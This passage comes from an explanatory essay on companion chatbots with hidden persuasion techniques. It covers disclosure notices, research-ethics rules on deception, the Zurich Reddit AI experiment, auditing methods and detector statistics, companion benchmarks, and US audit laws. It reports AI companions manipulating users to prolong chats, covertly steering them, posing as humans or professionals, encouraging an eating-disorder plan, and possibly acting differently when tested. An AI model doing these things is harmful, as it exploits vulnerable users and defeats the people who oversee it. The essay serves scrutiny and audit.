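> Robin is an AI made by Fernhill. If your messages suggest that you're lonely, Robin may remind you of good times with people you know, to encourage you to see them. You can see and correct our guess about your mood in Settings. We make money when you subscribe, but we don't use these reminders to keep you chatting or to sell subscriptions. You can turn them off at any time, and Robin will talk to you just as before.

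This covers all five things an operator can hide. A few edits would make it nearly useless without making it false.

| Informative wording | Uninformative wording | What Marta would no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| "remind you of good times with people you know" | "use proven techniques" | The method |
| "to encourage you to see them" | "to support your wellbeing" | An aim she might not share |
| "If your messages suggest that you're lonely" | "to personalise your experience" | That the system guesses her state of mind |
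| "We make money when you subscribe, but…" | Left out | Who benefits |
| "You can turn them off at any time" | "You can stop using Robin at any time" | That she can refuse the technique and keep the companion |

With these edits, Marta would read that Robin uses proven techniques to support her wellbeing and personalise her experience. An operator could publish the same sentence even if Robin were discouraging her from seeing people. This suggests testing a notice by asking whether the operator would have to rewrite it after changing the technique or reversing its aim.

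Robin's actual operator couldn't truthfully use the informative version, because of the fifteen-minute rule. The operator would have to drop the rule or add something few companies would want to print, such as "In the last week of a free trial, Robin tries to keep you talking, because people who chat longer subscribe more often."

### Secrets that people agree to in advance

Sometimes a person can reasonably agree not to hear everything yet. Psychologists have rules for this because some experiments would fail if participants knew what was being tested. The APA code's standard on deception, reproduced in textbooks such as Texas State University's *Research Ethics*, sets four main conditions. The study must be valuable enough to justify the deception, and there must be no feasible, effective way to do it without deception. Researchers can't deceive participants about anything reasonably expected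 to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must also explain the deception as early as feasible (called debriefing) and let participants withdraw their data.

Economists are stricter and generally forbid deception in experiments, according to *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016). The paper also cites surveys in which people found omissions more acceptable than outright lies. By that standard, Day's hidden strategies were easier to excuse than its denial that it was an AI.

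Researchers can still ask for a kind of permission before deceiving volunteers. Athabasca University's *Principle E* describes forewarning, which means telling volunteers that a study may involve deception and that they will get the details at the end. It also describes a check in which researchers explain the whole study, including the deception, to people who won't take part and ask whether they would have agreed to it. If more than about 5% say no, going ahead is ill-advised. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* also encourages researchers to tell people about deception beforehand when appropriate, and it lets the university's review board relax the rules on consent only when the risk is minimal.

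### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", the forum's award for changing someone's mind, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that another AI read people's posting histories to guess their age, race, location and politics. The AI's instructions falsely stated that these people had given informed consent.

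The researchers made a version of the necessity argument, writing that disclosing the use of AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The researchers had a fairly good case that their study was valuable. It matters whether AI can change minds in an ordinary online argument, and the university considered the insights important. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) puts the AI's success rate at three to six times that of humans. But Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for not controlling for other bots, trolls and deleted posts, which makes that comparison harder to trust. The researchers decided not to publish after the outcry, so the public gained less than they had promised.

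The claim that there was no alternative is only partly convincing. Labelling every comment as AI would have changed what the study measured. However, OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) studied a riskier kind of persuasion openly. It obtained consent, warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, did not conceal the AI, and corrected the false claims before participants left. Neither method shows how undisclosed AI performs among people who aren't expecting it, but both answer much of the question.

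The researchers read every comment before posting it, and the university called the risks minimal. Samia Hurst, the bioethicist Horizons interviewed, thinks the trauma therapist persona probably took the study out of the low-risk category. People don't share traumatic events in everyday life, she said, and someone who did so here would have been confiding in a fake professional.

The researchers failed to debrief their subjects. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that the researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025 but never told the people they had experimented on. Those people found out from the moderators, who had first corresponded with the researchers for more than a month, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

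An ethics committee had reviewed the plan and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, the moderators say the researchers switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

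Hurst would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let people withdraw their data, so she might have accepted some concealment. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report drew a similar point from Sissela Bok's work, that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing the secret itself. The researchers could have asked the forum whether it would accept deceptive posts for research. The reader suspected that most members would have refused, but said that expecting a refusal never justifies not asking.

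### Could an operator get the same permission?

The Day study is a closer precedent for companion apps and, apart from the lie about being human, a better one. An ethics committee approved it, participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers revealed the strategies at the end and let people withdraw their data. Shen and colleagues were more explicit about the concealment, telling participants in the consent form that they were leaving out some details to keep the results valid.

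Walter's operator could ask him something similar: "For the next four weeks, your companion may try a new way of encouraging you to see friends. We'll explain it on 1 June. You can stop at any time." If he agreed, he would know what the undisclosed technique was for and when it would be explained. The operator would still need evidence that an open version didn't work, and a reviewer who could stop the trial, which the Zurich committee had no power to do. The explanation on 1 June should come from the company, because Walter may not want to disappoint the companion.

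The fifteen-minute rule would fail the first condition, because more subscriptions are not the kind of value that justifies deceiving people. It would probably fail the 5% test as well. The operator could check by describing the rule to 200 users, and the rule would fail if more than ten said they would refuse.

This kind of permission also ends once Walter has heard the explanation. After that, the operator can keep using the technique only if it does so openly. The research rules can therefore justify a short trial of a hidden technique, but not an app that conceals one for as long as people use it.

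### Children and people who can't consent

A fifteen-year-old may understand the eighty-word notice and still be unable to resist a character she loves. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) recommends transparency, disclosure of paid content and better parental controls, and advises against relying on warning labels. Parents can only control what they know about, so they need the public list even more than Marta does.

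But a parent's permission shouldn't be enough. A father might approve a companion that secretly steered his daughter away from her girlfriend. With children, the operator should tell both the parent and the child about any technique, in words the child can understand, and should not use techniques that exploit attachment at all. It also shouldn't ask a child to agree to a secret trial like Walter's, because she is poorly placed to judge what she is agreeing to.

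Adults can also lack the capacity to consent, sometimes only temporarily. Suppose Irene has dementia, and by evening she has forgotten the notice her son read to her that morning. He can consent on her behalf to reminders about her friends, but the companion should still explain them briefly whenever she asks, even if she asked an hour ago. An operator that knows about her condition has no good reason to use techniques that prolong her conversations for its own profit, because she can't remember the information she would need to resist them.

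The best time to ask for consent from someone whose capacity to give it comes and goes is when she is well. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask her companion to tell her if she seems to be hardly sleeping and planning large purchases, and to suggest that she call her sister. She may find this infuriating during a manic episode, but the companion has nothing to hide when it follows her instruction, because she chose the method and knew its purpose.

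## How could an auditor find hidden techniques?

Suppose Robin's operator publishes the eighty-word notice, promising not to use the reminders to keep people chatting. Marta can't check whether the operator keeps that promise. An auditor could check by reading the operator's documents, running test users through long conversations, comparing the results with the notice, sampling real conversations and measuring the technique's effects on people. Outsiders can already do some of this, but the rest requires the operator's cooperation or a law that compels it.

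### Reading the documents

The auditor should first ask for every system prompt, including the notes that the software inserts about individual users. Asking for the complete text that the model received in a few hundred conversations would be even safer, because that text is harder to sanitize than a file of prompts.

To find techniques that come from training, the auditor needs to know what the developer rewarded and what it told its paid raters to look for. Robin's operator may not have this information if it rents its model from another company.

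The auditor should also ask how the operator chooses between versions of its product. Companies commonly show two versions to different groups of users and keep the one that does better on some measure. Suppose the operator tests two of Robin's goodbyes each week and keeps the one that leads to longer sessions. After twenty weeks, Robin may be very hard to leave, even though nobody wrote an instruction to make it so. The record of those choices would show what the operator was selecting for, though the operator would probably be more reluctant to hand it over than any other document.

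A chatbot's own account of itself can't replace these records. For *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), researchers ran a companion called Lita in nine colleagues' Slack workspace for a month, then compared users' beliefs about Lita's descriptions of itself with records of what the software had done. If Robin told Marta that it had been thinking about her pottery class all week, only records like these could show where the remark came from.

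### Running test users

Outsiders can test what a companion does without the operator's help, as De Freitas and colleagues did with 1,200 simulated goodbyes. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine people, including some with depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. Most companion apps offer no way for other software to connect to them, so the researchers automated a web browser to type the messages. Apps may treat a new account differently from an established one, so each persona spent 40 exchanges getting acquainted before raising anything risky.

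In conversations designed to draw out harmful replies, about 15% of Replika's replies and about 36% of Character.AI's were harmful. Most of the harmful replies sounded warm and supportive. When a persona with an eating disorder planned to skip food for a day, Replika answered, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." These rates don't measure how often ordinary users get such replies.

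To find a rule like Robin's, an auditor would need to leave memory on and keep testing for weeks. The most useful method would be to create matched accounts, perhaps 100 pairs that send the same kinds of messages, with one account in each pair in the last week of a free trial and the other already subscribed. If Robin asked the trial users more questions at bedtime, the auditor would have good evidence of a rule tied to the trial without seeing the prompt, but wouldn't know whether anyone intended it.

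An operator may close test accounts when it notices them. Juneja and Lomidze cite American court rulings and a 2022 Justice Department policy that support good-faith research on online platforms, but a researcher who is safe from prosecution can still lose access. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a test that finds no hidden techniques is less reliable than it may seem.

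### Comparing the results with the notice

The auditor can now check each sentence of the notice. For example, Robin's notice says that users can turn the reminders off and that Robin will then talk to them just as before. The auditor can test this with two matched accounts, one with the reminders on and the other with them off. If Robin becomes curt with the user who has them off, the promise is false.

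The promise that the reminders aren't there to sell subscriptions is harder to test, because it concerns a purpose. The auditor has to go back to the documents, particularly to the measure the operator used to decide to keep the reminders. The auditor should also check each instruction in the prompt against the notice, because some instructions apply so rarely that no test user will trigger them.

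### Sampling real conversations

An auditor can use test users to find out what a companion can do, but needs real conversations to find out how often it does it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed chats donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. Of 303 people in the original survey, 167 agreed to donate. After removing people who had sent only screenshots, and chats that were purely role-play, the researchers had 114 conversations from 110 adults. They referred to people only by identifiers, lightly paraphrased every quotation, and ran the analysis on their own computers so that no outside AI company received the text.

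They studied users' behaviour, not the chatbot's techniques, but their results matter for anyone designing a sample. Signs of emotional overreliance, such as leaving important judgments to the chatbot, appeared in 63% of the conversations but in only about 10% of the users' messages. Observable harm to the person or their relationships appeared in 10.5% of conversations. An auditor who drew single messages at random would mostly read ordinary chat, so the auditor should sample whole histories. Brinsa makes a similar point about California's new rules for children, under which a pattern of replies can be a violation even when no single reply is.

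Donors are also unrepresentative, since people who are ashamed of their chats probably won't donate them. An operator holds everyone's conversations and could draw a random sample, but its users haven't agreed to let a stranger read them. One compromise is to tell users at sign-up that an auditor may read a small sample, let them refuse, and run the first search on the operator's own servers. Removing names would not be enough to protect users' privacy, because someone who writes every night about her divorce and her employer is easy to recognise.

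### Measuring effects on users

How often a model uses a technique doesn't show how much the technique affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the covert goal but was told not to deceive and wasn't instructed to manipulate. A third group read cards with one-sided information.

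In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or fear, when the model was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. An operator can therefore get some manipulation by giving a model a goal, without asking it to manipulate. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's opinions or got them to sign a petition, so counting cues would have given a poor estimate of the effect. The results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so an auditor can't assume that a test on Americans covers users elsewhere.

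The most direct test of Robin would be to switch off the fifteen-minute rule for a random half of trial users, then compare how long the two groups stay, when they go to bed and how lonely they feel a month later. Only the operator can run this test. Outsiders can experiment on an imitation they build, but they will be guessing at Robin's instructions.

| Step | What outsiders can do | What needs the operator or a legal power |
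|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read published or leaked prompts | Obtain full prompts, training rewards and records of product tests |
| Test users | Most of it, until the operator closes the accounts | Use many accounts with known settings |
| Comparison with the notice | Check promises about behaviour | Check promises about purpose |
| Real conversations | Study chats that users donate | Draw a random sample |
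| Effects | Survey users; experiment on an imitation | Switch the technique off for some users |

### Why reviewers disagree

At several of these steps, somebody has to decide whether a reply is manipulative, and people often disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

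Kappa is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers read 100 replies and each calls ten of them manipulative. If they had picked their ten at random, they would still agree on about 82 replies, nearly all of which both would have called harmless. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Despite agreeing on 90 replies overall, they agreed on only five of the 15 that at least one of them called manipulative.

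Two DISARM researchers separately labelled 100 of their chatbot's replies. Although they knew the project's list of 17 tactics well, they agreed only moderately on which tactic a reply used, with kappas from 0.35 to 0.49. A language-model classifier hardly agreed with them at all, with kappas from 0.01 to 0.11. With the numbers in the example above, a kappa of 0.05 would mean agreeing on about 83 replies, one more than expected by chance. Smith and colleagues call reliable detection from the text alone an open problem.

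Hidden techniques are hard to identify partly because auditors can't tell a reply's purpose from its wording alone. A friend might ask "What was it she said?" out of kindness, while an operator might use the same question to keep users chatting longer. An auditor who has read the AI's instructions can label such a reply with more confidence, which is another reason to start with the documents.

A detector can miss many harmful replies and still have high reported accuracy. Juneja and Lomidze's classifier agreed with human labels on whether a reply was harmful in 86.8% of 250 exchanges. But if about 15% of the replies in that sample were harmful, as in Replika's replies overall, a classifier that called every reply harmless would have been right about 85% of the time.

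Narrower questions seem to help. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) asked a model to judge whether one defined behaviour occurred anywhere in a conversation. The model matched the majority of outside experts 83% of the time (a kappa of 0.67). The experts agreed less with one another, scoring between 0.12 and 0.54 on a statistic similar to kappa for four criteria that several of them rated.

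An auditor can also test a detector on conversations where manipulative tactics have been planted, since a detector that misses those will presumably miss Robin's too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a chatbot that writes its replies live but has instructions to use a particular manipulative design at certain turns, such as favouring a brand. The chatbot didn't always follow these instructions, so the researchers had to check that it had.

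### What a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor runs 300 test conversations with Robin and finds no violation. If 1% of all conversations contained one, the chance of getting 300 clean ones would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. So the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. On an app with a million conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 conversations with violations daily. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after a clean test is three divided by the number of conversations, so lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean conversations.

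That calculation holds only if the test conversations resemble the real ones. If none of the auditor's accounts is in the last week of a free trial, the auditor will never see the fifteen-minute rule, however many conversations they run.

### What a flag proves

An auditor with millions of real messages needs software to find the suspicious ones. Suppose 2% of Robin's replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 replies, it would flag 16 of the 20 manipulative ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. So 16 of its 114 flags, or about 14%, would be correct.

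The detector still helps, because a flagged reply is seven times as likely to be manipulative as one drawn at random. Somebody has to read the flagged replies before accusing the operator of anything, though. Applying a second detector with the same error rates to only the flagged replies would raise the share of correct flags to about 57% if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. But two language models trained on similar text probably make many of the same mistakes.

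The flags also give an unreliable estimate of how common manipulation is. An auditor who knows the detector's exact error rates can calculate the true rate of 2% from 114 flags. But if the detector actually flags 11% of harmless replies and the auditor believes it flags 10%, the auditor will still calculate 2% from 114 flags when the true rate is only about 0.6%.

### What current benchmarks have found

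A benchmark is a standard set of tests that lets researchers compare models. *DarkBench* (2025), an early one, covers manipulative patterns such as flattery and keeping users from leaving. It also checks whether models acting as judges go easier on models from their own family. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts based on 31 companionship behaviours. All the models tested, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries.

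Both rely on single prompts, and many problems take longer to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues studied 14 human-like behaviours and found that, for nine of them, at least half the instances first appeared after the opening exchange. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) cites that study and therefore has a model play four adults who grow steadily more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 exchanges. One is a recently widowed retiree who starts with small talk. For comparison, the model also plays versions of the same characters who stay unattached.

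Researchers tested eight models that were free to use in April 2026, scoring each reply from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the user's attachment. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.14, the two GPT-5 models about 0.4, the two Gemini models about 0.8, and an older fast version of Grok 0.99. One Grok model told a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Models from the same company scored much more alike than models of similar size, which suggests that the companies' training choices affect the scores and could be changed.

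Two models judged every conversation, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They ranked the eight chatbots almost identically, so the order doesn't seem to come from a judge favouring models from its own company. But they disagreed on 10 of 24 planned tests of whether a particular kind of pressure made a chatbot worse, largely because the first judge gave the lowest score to 52% of replies and the second to 9%. An auditor using such judges can say with some confidence that one companion is worse than another, but any estimate of how often a companion breaks the rules would depend heavily on the judge.

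ImpactBench covers newer models and many more kinds of behaviour. Across ten models and 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six exchanges, the models showed the helpful behaviours 69% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 53% of the time. For emotional dependence, they avoided the harmful behaviours, such as claiming to love the user, only 35% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on this, at 60%. The models avoided inviting the user to continue or come back only 1.7% of the time, a rate so low that the test may be counting some ordinary politeness, like "let me know how it goes", as harmful. Reviewers also rated the pressure from the simulated users as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they checked.

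*CompanionBench* (2026), which covers Chinese and English, tries to distinguish real support from a warm manner. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom. Users who choose a companion by how warm it feels may therefore choose one that supports them poorly.

These benchmarks mostly test the underlying models, without the instructions that a companion's operator adds, so none of them would have found the fifteen-minute rule. They can still help an operator choose a model and show regulators which developers have done better.

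### Would the new audit duties reach companions?

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require outside audits of large companies that develop the most advanced AI models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual audits begin in 2028, and the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. An auditor of Robin would need this kind of access.

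However, DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the part of the law on its safety framework. The law is mainly about catastrophic risks, and keeping Marta up for twenty minutes is not one. Robin's operator is also unlikely to count as a large developer if it only rents a model. The audit might cover manipulation if a developer had included it in its framework. Google, for instance, has reported results from manipulation tests under its Frontier Safety Framework. Even then, the auditor would examine the model, not what each operator tells it to do.

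California's Adam's Law comes closest, because its audits cover companion chatbots. According to the official digest, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, an independent auditor must report whether the operator has adopted and followed policies to comply with the law, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The law restricts discouraging a child from taking a break, so the auditor would have a reason to look for something like the fifteen-minute rule. But the audits concern children's safety, so an operator could pass while using the same rule on verified adults.

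Few people will read the results, because the attorney general can obtain a report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Under earlier versions of the bill, the attorney general would have received every report and published an annual summary. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

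### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor and pays the fee. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes two safeguards. The auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the results. These rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

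It seems fair for operators to pay for audits, since they profit from the product and the public shouldn't have to. The bigger problem is who chooses the auditor. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list for a fixed term of several years, so that an operator couldn't drop one over a bad report. An earlier version of California's bill would have partly addressed this problem. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it would have had the attorney general write rules on auditors' independence and eligibility, and set up a way for the public to complain about companion chatbots.

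Assigning auditors would be slow if there were too few of them. The same analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide, and a good audit needs both someone who understands psychotherapy and someone who can read training records. A regulator might start with the largest apps and those that many children use.

Official auditors would also need competition from independent researchers. Harvard Business School partly funded the study of farewells, for example, and no operator chose the researchers or could end their contract. A law that stopped operators from closing qualified researchers' accounts would cost little and let outsiders check both the auditors and the operators.
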